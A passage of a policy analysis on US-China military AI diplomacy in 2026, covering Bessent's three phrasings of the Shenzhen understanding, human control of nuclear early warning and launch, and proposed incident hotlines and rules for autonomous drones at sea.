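Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the SI Dialogue by early December. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes still listed the talks as upcoming.

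The governments met their deadline if the exchange was the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed AI. Yonhap had understood the White House to mean that meeting. But if officials were supposed to meet and compare testing methods, which the presidents couldn't do in an afternoon with a crowded agenda, there is no public sign that they did.

### Three descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement

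Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent described the result on the American television channel CNBC the next day, after flying home. Lawder and Chiacu quote him putting it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

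He treated these as the same agreement, but they would cover very different things. The table shows how each would apply to five uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Not "autonomous for major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at a missile while a sailor holds a veto | Complies, if a veto counts as involvement | Probably too small to fall under the rule | Too small to fall under the rule |
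| A Harpy finds and attacks a radar by itself | Violation, unless launching it counts as involvement | Probably too small to fall under the rule | Too small to fall under the rule |
| Officers approve a thousand targets a day from a ranked list | Complies | Complies, at least formally | Complies |
| A general orders an offensive and drones pick every target | Violation, unless the general's order counts as involvement | Probably a violation | Complies, because the general launched it |
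| Software launches a nuclear missile without an order | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The promise about "any military decisions" is the broadest. Taken literally, it would apply to every target a drone selects, and both countries would have to give up weapons they own or are developing. Trump and Xi probably did not agree to this in one meeting without telling anyone what would happen to those weapons. They may have meant only that a person should be involved at some point, and a commander who launches a drone swarm for an hour would already meet that requirement.

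Barring AI from being "autonomous for major military actions" would require more human involvement in large attacks, but none in small ones. A strike on a headquarters is presumably major, but a warning burst from a drone boat presumably isn't, and neither is a single missile from an air-defence battery that has mistaken a patrol plane for an attacker. Yet small actions like these are a likely way for a war to start by mistake, and only the promise about "any military decisions" would clearly cover them.

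The line about launching a "major military operation" requires almost nothing new because, as far as anyone knows, a person already orders every large operation in both armed forces. A general could give the order and then let software choose targets for days without breaking the rule.

Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his exact words may not deserve this much weight, but there is no official text to use instead. He did not define "involved", and the word covers even the officer with 14 minutes and a ranked list. It is also weaker than "in command", the phrase he had used about human judgment ten days earlier.

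### What China has said about Shenzhen

The Chinese account of the meeting contains nothing about military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but this was not an agreement between the presidents. The only new step Xinhua describes as a joint decision is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

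In the longer Chinese version, Trump proposes more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua's reporters use "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's, so China evidently still hadn't adopted the American term. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, also list four of the Chinese officials who attended: Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; Wang Yi, the foreign minister; He Lifeng; and Huang Kunming, who heads the party in Guangdong province. They name nobody from the defence ministry or the PLA, although the list is incomplete. Xi could still make a promise for the PLA because he chairs the commission that commands it, just as Trump is commander-in-chief of the US armed forces.

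Press coverage doesn't supply the missing details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it gives no terms. It also reports Trump saying that they hadn't discussed what superintelligence means. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes two contrasting approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. That doesn't contradict Bessent, since a rule for armed forces need not restrict any company. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

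Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, on the same trip, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Bessent described the understanding on military AI as between Trump and Xi alone.

China's silence has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the military point in conversation and seen no reason to publicise it. Chinese officials may think that "under human control" already covers it. Or Xi may have made his usual general statement, which Bessent then made more specific. The dispute over the name "super intelligence" makes this last explanation quite plausible. But China doesn't seem to have contradicted Bessent, and his account fits what Chinese diplomats have said for years about keeping weapons under human control. For now, it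 is safest to say that the American side reports an understanding, but the Chinese side has confirmed only the general principle.

Trump hasn't publicly traded advanced chips for vague promises, which some senators had feared he would do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. The United States doesn't seem to have conceded much for the understanding, which may partly explain why it contains so little.

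### How Shenzhen compares with Lima

| | Lima, 16 November 2024 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Nuclear weapons, plus a general call for prudence with other military AI | All military AI or only "major" uses, depending on Bessent's phrase |
| What humans must do | Control the decision to use the weapons | Be "involved" |
| Form | Matching statements from both governments, unsigned | A television interview by Bessent; China confirms only human control of AI in general |
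| Definitions | None | None for "involved", "major" or "autonomous" |
| Follow-up | None announced | An SI Dialogue and an action plan, neither with a published military task |
| Means of checking | None | None announced |

The Lima commitment is narrower than the Shenzhen understanding, since it covers one kind of weapon and one decision, but it is firmer because both governments have endorsed it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would matter more if China confirmed it in its widest form, because it would apply to weapons that the two armed forces might actually use against each other in the Taiwan Strait.

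Even for nuclear weapons, the Shenzhen commitment doesn't clearly improve on the Lima one. Bessent's version would cover a nuclear launch, since that is a major military action, but someone can be involved in a launch without controlling it. If software reports an attack and selects the response, an officer who then turns a key is involved, but few people would call that human control. If negotiators ever combine the two commitments in one text, they would do well to keep the word "control" from Lima.

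Shenzhen's one advantage is that the two governments are still talking. The Lima statement came at the end of Biden's term, and his officials never held a second round of the Geneva talks. Trump and Xi have met three times in seven months and have created a dialogue that could take up the details. But the dialogue's published purpose so far is to discuss risks and benefits, and neither government has assigned it any work on weapons.

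### How analysts judge the results

Analysts in both countries have mostly praised the new meetings and channels rather than any promise about AI. Analysts cited by CBS News said the September summit brought no major breakthroughs but created working groups that could stop disputes from growing. Da Wei, who directs a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the AI dialogue and the system for reporting incidents "particularly important" in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026). Diao Daming of Renmin University told China Media Group that the two countries could act as twin engines for the global governance of AI.

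Both Chinese scholars spoke to state media just after a visit that those outlets were celebrating, so their enthusiasm isn't strong evidence. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

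All of them spoke before Shenzhen, but Kreps's point still seems right. An agreement that a human must be involved in launching a major operation wouldn't make either country give up an advantage, so reaching it doesn't show that they can overcome their rivalry. A promise to keep an operator in charge of each drone strike would test whether they can.

Singer had recommended in May that the governments discuss only the most extreme risks, starting with how to test AI models. He thought the chances were better than in 2024 because Chinese laboratories had begun to take those risks seriously. Bessent's plans for the SI Dialogue are similar. This approach could leave out weapons altogether, because neither military is likely to show the other how it tests its targeting software.

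### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, although the September list of outcomes recorded only that Xi "intends" to come. Lawder and Chiacu expect the meeting to deal with two unfinished trade issues, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. They don't mention AI on the agenda. Bessent said he was approaching the summit from "a very realistic point of view".

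Xinhua gives no date for the planned action plan, which would be an obvious place to record what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen. The military memorandum on crisis communication is also unfinished. It was promised soon in the September list, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen omits it. Signing it in Miami would be useful even if the presidents said nothing more about AI. If they do discuss AI again, the first thing to check is whether both governments publish the same sentence, as they did after Lima.

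## What would human control of nuclear weapons require in practice?

Even if Trump and Xi repeat the Lima commitment in Miami, it will cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader bases that decision on information that other people and machines have prepared, and other people and machines then carry it out.

### From the satellite to the missile

American doctrine separates the president's authority over nuclear weapons from the people, equipment and communications through which he exercises it. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and that many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could do so.

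The table reads the Lima wording strictly, as a rule about who decides.

| Stage | What AI could do | What the principle forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out the heat of a rocket engine from sunlight and fires | Nothing | Software may discard data before anyone sees it |
| Warning assessment | Combine satellite and radar data and estimate how likely an attack is | Nothing | Software may declare an attack with no officer checking |
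| Advice to the leader | Predict the enemy's next move and rank possible responses | Nothing, if the leader can refuse | Software may choose which options the leader sees |
| Decision | Choose a response and authorise it | Software authorising nuclear use | How much time and evidence the leader must have |
| Transmission | Route the order around damaged links and check that it is genuine | Software creating an order that no leader gave | Automatic relay of a real order |
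| Launch and guidance | Fire the missiles and steer them | Firing without a leader's order | Firing a real order with no crew to question it |

Armed forces automated parts of nuclear operations long ago. A ballistic missile steers itself, and nobody can recall it after launch. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Some of the sensors use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*.

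It is less clear how widely nuclear states have adopted more advanced AI. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that this was under way. Part of their disagreement may be over what counts as AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Governments therefore probably still have time to set rules before their forces depend on such software.

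American policy already covers more than the Lima wording. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects nuclear states' pledges. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration repeated much of this in May 2026. The pledge covers warning and advice ("informing") as well as transmission and launch ("executing"). China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", a phrase that probably doesn't include a satellite or a program that assesses warnings. The two countries' published positions therefore differ most in the first three rows of the table. The American wording doesn't define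 involvement in those rows, though, and an officer who clicks "confirm" might satisfy it.

### A launch that keeps the promise

Suppose an American satellite detects twelve bright points over northern China, and warning software labels them as missiles heading for American silos, with 98 percent confidence. The points are actually sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that was not in the software's training data. An officer checks whether the system is working properly, and every available measure shows that it is.

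Real missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. After the staff assess the warning and allow time to send an order, the president has perhaps eight minutes to decide. He asks his generals whether they believe the warning. They do, because they have all read the same screen. A second program has ranked three responses, and he chooses the one ranked first. Officers authenticate the order, and the launch crews turn their keys.

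The president controlled the decision, so the United States kept the Lima promise. The software's error still caused the launch, because the president would not have ordered it with accurate information.

The 98 percent figure can mislead the president because it measures how closely the points resemble missiles, not how likely it is that China has attacked. Suppose the software catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days (about 27 years). If the chance of a Chinese attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is only about 1 percent likely to be real. If the two navies are already shooting at each other and the daily chance has risen to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real. These numbers are invented, but the logic applies to any warning system. Somebody has to judge whether the other country would attack that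 day, because the satellite data doesn't show this.

AI could distort that judgement too. If a chatbot had helped write an intelligence summary the night before, and had wrongly reported that China was preparing for war, the president would take the alarm as confirmation. He might not know that software had supplied both pieces of evidence. Shanahan says in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most consequential risks may come from this kind of influence rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons.

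The president could also have waited. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea, so it could retaliate even after losing its silos. But Shanahan worries that AI could help a rival find submarines and mobile launchers. A leader who expects to lose those weapons has a reason to use them early, and would find it harder to wait when a warning is doubtful.

### What Stanislav Petrov added

Something close to the first half of this example happened on 26 September 1983. NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* describes how a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was at the console. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

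He later told interviewers that he had expected the United States to open a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to rule out an attack. He had no proof that the alarm was false, and years later he put the odds at about even.

Petrov assessed the warning using an idea of how a war would probably start, which the satellite system didn't have. His job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch weapons. The Lima wording doesn't restrict automation at the warning stage, so a government could replace every officer in Petrov's position with software and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

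This case suggests that an officer needs some evidence from outside the software, a little time and permission to disagree. A program that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could remove that independent evidence even if the officer stays at the console. But one officer's good guess doesn't prove that people assess warnings better than software. If the attack had been real, his scepticism would have left the Soviet leaders several minutes less to respond. The crew of the USS Vincennes also rejected a machine's output, and they were wrong.

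### Banning automated launch

The simplest proposal is a formal ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, planned to seek a global agreement that AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a person in the loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow such launches but haven't formally renounced them.

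Critics say the ban would prohibit something nobody wants to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. A rival may not believe that a president would risk his own cities for a distant ally, but it might believe the threat if a machine he can't overrule controlled the launch. A government might also automate because it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send a launch order if its leaders were dead, though it apparently left the last step to officers in a bunker.

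The ban would thus rule out something a frightened government might want, and Washington and Beijing would give up little by accepting it now. The ban would not have stopped the launch in the example.

### Talks between experts

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, say they want specialists from both countries to work out what the principle means in practice. Some critics say that talks encourage accommodation with Beijing, but Stokes and Remler reply that diplomats can also use them to deliver firm messages. They answer the concern that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China by saying that Washington already has a policy on military AI to promote. They concede that China has a poor record of keeping commitments, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.

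Their second reply is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because the United States has already promised more than it agreed with Xi in Lima. But unlike the 2024 talks in Geneva, new talks would need to include military officers, especially those who run warning systems.

Experts might start with definitions. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that governments' disagreement over terms such as "human control" holds back common standards. Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Washington and Beijing could get around the dispute over terms by deciding whether software may declare an attack before an officer has looked at the data, whether it may put forces on alert, and whether a different kind of sensor must confirm the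 warning.

Each government could decide separately what human control requires, and the two could exchange their answers as statements of national policy. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends an even less demanding step, in which the two presidents would share their views of how AI might cause nuclear escalation. An exchange of policies would at first reveal more about China than about the United States, which has already published a good deal about its nuclear procedures.

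### Rules for warning and advice

Rules for early warning would do the most to prevent the launch in the example. They could require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, let officers see the original data and protect anyone who reports a false alarm. Shanahan proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Under that rule, the president would have known where the intelligence summary came from.

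Shanahan is most wary of AI agents, which take actions by themselves. He returned to the subject in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, an article in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine. In a passage that CNAS highlights, he warns that it is much easier to tell an agent what to accomplish than to spell out everything else that matters. An agent told by staff to "confirm the attack" might look for evidence that the attack was real.

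Banning AI from every stage would give up some benefits. Lin (2025) sees opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues more convincingly that a president with only minutes to decide already does so under terrible conditions, and that software could help compare the damage different responses would do. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

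Estimating damage seems a safer use of AI than forecasting what Xi would do after a nuclear strike, because engineers can test damage estimates in advance against known facts about weapons and cities, while nobody can test such a forecast. Language models also often change their answers when researchers repeat the same crisis question, which makes them poor advisers when advice is needed within eight minutes.

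Secrecy is the most serious objection to shared rules on early warning. If China learned that American officers always wait for radar to confirm a satellite's report, it would know which radars to blind. Perry World House answers part of this objection by pointing out that much of the technology has commercial origins, so an agreement could refer to testing practices that are already partly public. It also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough that rules would not go out of date within months. Such an agreement could work for software testing, but less well for the exact evidence a country needs before it believes it is under attack.

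A government can also examine its own systems without telling anyone the details. NTI wants every nuclear state to check for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a launch, and to include AI in this "fail-safe" review. The United States carried out a fail-safe review between 2022 and 2024. NTI (2026) describes a possible plan of work that includes promoting a review in China and a joint or coordinated statement by the two governments. The plan would also move the existing exchanges to "Track 1.5", where officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts. A review is worth doing even if the other side doesn't do one, so it passes Senator Banks's test for proposals that assume China may cheat. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for independent audits, which are more useful than a government's review of itself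 but raise the secrecy problem again.

### Leaving the other side's networks alone

An enemy might also cause the false warning by tampering with the software. Shanahan warns that manipulated AI could spread errors through connected systems, and that faked audio or video of a leader could mislead people in a crisis. A pledge not to attack each other's nuclear command networks, with ordinary cyberattacks or with AI, would address this danger. Both countries have reason to want this, because a leader who can't trust his warning system or reach his forces is dangerous to everyone.

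Those networks are hard to define. Some of the same satellites and communication links may serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a navy that promised to leave them alone would give up useful targets in a war over Taiwan. Entering a network to read messages also looks much like preparing to shut it down. And some military planners want to disable missiles before launch, an approach called "left of launch" that The New Republic describes as an overlooked way for a conflict to escalate. A government that relied on this approach would be reluctant to sign the pledge, or might sign it and keep its tools. A narrower promise not to feed false data into early-warning systems would be easier to define and would still cover the most frightening case.

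### China's place at the table

China doesn't want to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and it sees little reason to accept limits while it is building more. Perry World House nonetheless thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. A rule that an officer must assess every warning wouldn't require anyone to count China's missiles or reveal where they are.

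Chinese specialists share some of the American worries. According to a summary by SIPRI (2026), they fear that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, speed up escalation, make it unclear who is responsible and lead to nuclear use, even as China pursues similar capabilities. These shared concerns make expert talks more promising, but they don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

How the United States presents the talks could affect China's response. The Arms Control Association wants Trump and Xi to discuss rules for AI as part of wider talks on nuclear risks, and seeks verifiable agreements to cap and reduce arsenals. Combining these goals makes sense for anyone who wants fewer nuclear weapons, but Chinese officials may suspect that talks about warning software will soon become talks about warheads, and decline both.

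## What rules have been proposed for drones and other conventional forces?

A first clash between the United States and China is more likely to involve boats, aircraft and drones than nuclear forces, because these already meet in the seas around Taiwan. Stokes and Remler of CNAS, who want expert talks on nuclear weapons, also urge Trump and Xi to discuss conventional forces. They ask what should happen when an autonomous ship from one country collides with one from the other. The two militaries' existing agreements barely help, because they were written for ships and aircraft with crews.

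### What navies have agreed before

In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces bumped each other's ships and staged mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes by the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

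The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use international signals when they manoeuvre nearby. They may not simulate attacks or shine lights at each other's bridges. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, and passes on information about incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals. Officials meet every year to review the rules. The agreement doesn't limit the size or weapons of either navy.

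Naval staffs negotiated all this in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical talks that drew little political attention. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships aside in the 1980s, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart.

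China long opposed a similar agreement because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries like the United States and the Soviet Union, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. In November 2014 the two defence ministries nevertheless signed a non-binding set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to the international collision regulations and a code for unplanned encounters that both navies had helped to write. A 2015 annex on aircraft left plenty of room for exceptions, and dangerous encounters continued. The annex said pilots should follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015).

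In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone. The survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two of them about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese ship sent out a small boat and picked one up, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The American crew radioed several times to demand it back. The Chinese crew replied only that they were "returning to normal operations", according to 6abc's *US Demands Return of Drone Seized by Chinese*. Four days after the seizure, a Chinese vessel handed the drone to an American destroyer near the same spot, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

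The Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that other states had no right to seize it. Under the 2014 rules, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, finds that the rules' definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships. China's foreign ministry said the episode showed that the two militaries had "quite smooth communication channels" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*). This is only half true, because talks between the governments got the drone back but the ship-to-ship calls achieved nothing. Four days would also be too long to wait if warships were closing in on each other.

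### An incident channel

A line for reporting accidents would require the least of either military. Washington and Beijing announced one for AI incidents in September 2026 but published no rules on what callers should disclose. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests some in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University. He wants callers to work out whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and to leave the question of blame until later. They would exchange the time of the event, what it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, any signs of fakery and the steps they were taking to contain it.

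In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat strikes an uncrewed American surveillance boat in fog at two in the morning, 30 nautical miles off Taiwan. The Chinese boat's software had misclassified the American boat as a fishing vessel and predicted that it would turn away. The American boat loses power and drifts. Both boats are unarmed, but neither navy knows that the other's boat is unarmed.

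| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The American operator's screen goes blank, which could mean a fault, jamming or an attack | The same |
| 02:20 | An American aircraft finds the Chinese boat circling the damaged one, as its software tells it to do after a collision. Officers remember 2016 and suspect a seizure | The duty officer at US Indo-Pacific Command calls the duty officer at the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, gives the time and position, and says the American boat has no crew and is adrift |
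| 02:50 | An American destroyer heads for the spot at full speed. The PLA sees it coming and sends two frigates | The PLA officer replies that nobody ordered a collision and that the Chinese boat will move two miles away |
| 04:00 | The American attaché in Beijing leaves a message at the defence ministry. Three warships are tracking one another on radar | The aircraft sees the Chinese boat leave. The American officer says that one destroyer is coming to collect the damaged boat, and gives its course and speed |
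| 06:00 | Each government publicly accuses the other of an attack | The destroyer lifts the boat aboard, and the two navies leave the question of fault for a later meeting |

The callers disclose very little. The Americans don't say what their boat was recording, how its radio link works or whether a person was steering it. The PLA doesn't share its boat's software or log, or say how many other boats are nearby. The most urgent point is whether the Chinese boat moves away, and the American officer can use the aircraft to check that without relying on the PLA.

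The channel still carries risks. A navy that reports losing control of a boat tells its rival where to find it and take its technology. A caller could also be an impostor using a cloned voice, so Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wants the two governments to agree on ways to verify calls and messages, and to promise not to fake each other's communications.

Kahl's ideas come from the best-established unofficial dialogue on the subject, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Kahl said at an event in January 2025 that he had led the American delegation for the past couple of years (Brookings, 2025). Participants can't commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss ideas that officials would hesitate to raise. Kahl's list of proposals appears in a joint publication of the dialogue, Sisson's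 *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

Formal rules for a crisis hotline don't ensure that calls get answered. The two militaries adopted such rules in 2015, as MarineLink reported, but China didn't answer a US call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Shugart argues that Chinese officials treat military contacts as a reward for behaviour they consider less hostile, and try to discourage American operations near China by making them seem riskier. If so, China is least likely to answer when relations are worst, which is when a call could help most. The two countries' military leaders spoke in December 2023 for the first time in over a year.

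In the collision example, both navies would have been left uncertain if the PLA duty officer wasn't allowed to reply. It might help to have duty officers run the hotline without involving ministers. If two duty officers tested it every week, answering it would become routine, and Beijing would have to deliberately decide to stop.

### Notice of exercises and deployments

Kahl also suggests that each military tell the other in advance about peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces, such as drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, goes further in the same publication, proposing advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. These measures would make it harder to mistake an exercise for an attack. For example, American commanders would react more calmly to 200 Chinese drones taking off opposite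 Taiwan if they had known the date for a week.

A country that announces its patrols and exercises in advance shows its rival where to point its satellites. American officers would also worry that announcing a drone patrol in waters China claims looks like asking permission, while the PLA would lose some of the intimidating effect of arriving unannounced. And a government planning a surprise attack could announce it as an exercise.

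Chinese participants are unsure how fast to go. In the June 2026 collection, Sun advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share on military matters "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in the Sisson publication that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path. Americans tend to hope that small measures like advance notice will build that trust, so the two sides can agree that notice is a good idea and still disagree about whether to start giving it.

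### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The most developed proposal is the "international autonomous incidents agreement" that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous military craft behave when they meet another country's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments would also share information about possible deployments to disputed areas, and their militaries would consult each other when questions came up, perhaps over a hotline.

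Their two models are the 1972 agreement and prize law, which European states developed over several centuries to govern ships in wartime. A captain at sea had to act largely on his own, and prize law set out which ships he could attack, what markings to carry and how to treat a captured crew. An autonomous boat that has lost its radio link is in a similar position, but it can't use common sense when the rules don't fit.

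The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think governments should write it down so that everyone knows what to expect. Ideally, a country that broke it would harm itself. They compare this with the ban on killing people who surrender, because an army that breaks that ban gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end.

They don't draft detailed rules for manoeuvring, but discuss a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous craft fires only if someone has fired on it. If both countries followed this rule, no properly working machine would fire first. The rule would forbid the warning burst in the earlier example of the two drone boats, so their exchange of fire would never begin. It wouldn't help if a boat's software misidentified a flare as gunfire and the boat fired in response.

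A government can announce a shoot-second rule on its own. Other countries can also observe whether a boat follows it, which they can't do with a rule about the boat's code. But Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that countries abandon such rules when obeying them becomes too great a military disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines that followed prize law had to surface and expose themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Navies armed with missiles have a similar problem because the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, so a shoot-second rule would mostly hold in peacetime.

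In a February 2020 article, the PLA senior colonel Zhou Bo called for confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### From the idea to a draft

The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in a workshop that followed believed people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. In a 2024 report, Shugart then worked out how the United States and China could adapt their existing rules.

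| Existing rule or practice | Problem with uncrewed craft | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Don't shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people | A drone has neither, and the rules don't mention its sensors | Don't blind navigation sensors or disrupt control links |
| Don't board or salvage a military vessel without consent | The definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships | Include them |
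| Talk by radio on the usual frequencies | The craft may not be equipped to use them | Provide working frequencies for uncrewed craft |
| Keep a lookout at all times | Nobody is aboard | Update the international collision regulations |

Shugart recommends proceeding in stages. The United States and its allies would first declare that they will apply the rules to their own uncrewed craft. Washington would then negotiate small amendments with Beijing, and later a fuller agreement that also keeps nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. Either country could suspend everything except the nuclear rule at any time. This makes the agreement much easier to sign, but a government could suspend the other rules just as a crisis begins.

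To test his options, Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, had experts play out a crisis in the South China Sea set six years in the future. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of drones. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. The rules would pass Senator Banks's test, and Shugart said the United States would give up little by adopting them, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway.

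China would give up more than the United States under these rules. If China wants to make American patrols near its coast feel risky, interfering with uncrewed ones is an easy way to do it, and the rules would prohibit that. In return, American forces would have to leave Chinese drones alone.

Shugart doubts that the rules would hold in a full-blown crisis and sees a possible benefit in breaking them, because sinking a drone allows a government to show resolve without killing anyone. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. If the drone had been a crewed aircraft, the Russian pilot's manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement, and the American public would probably have been much angrier. Rules that gave a drone boat the same status as a destroyer could make its loss harder to ignore.

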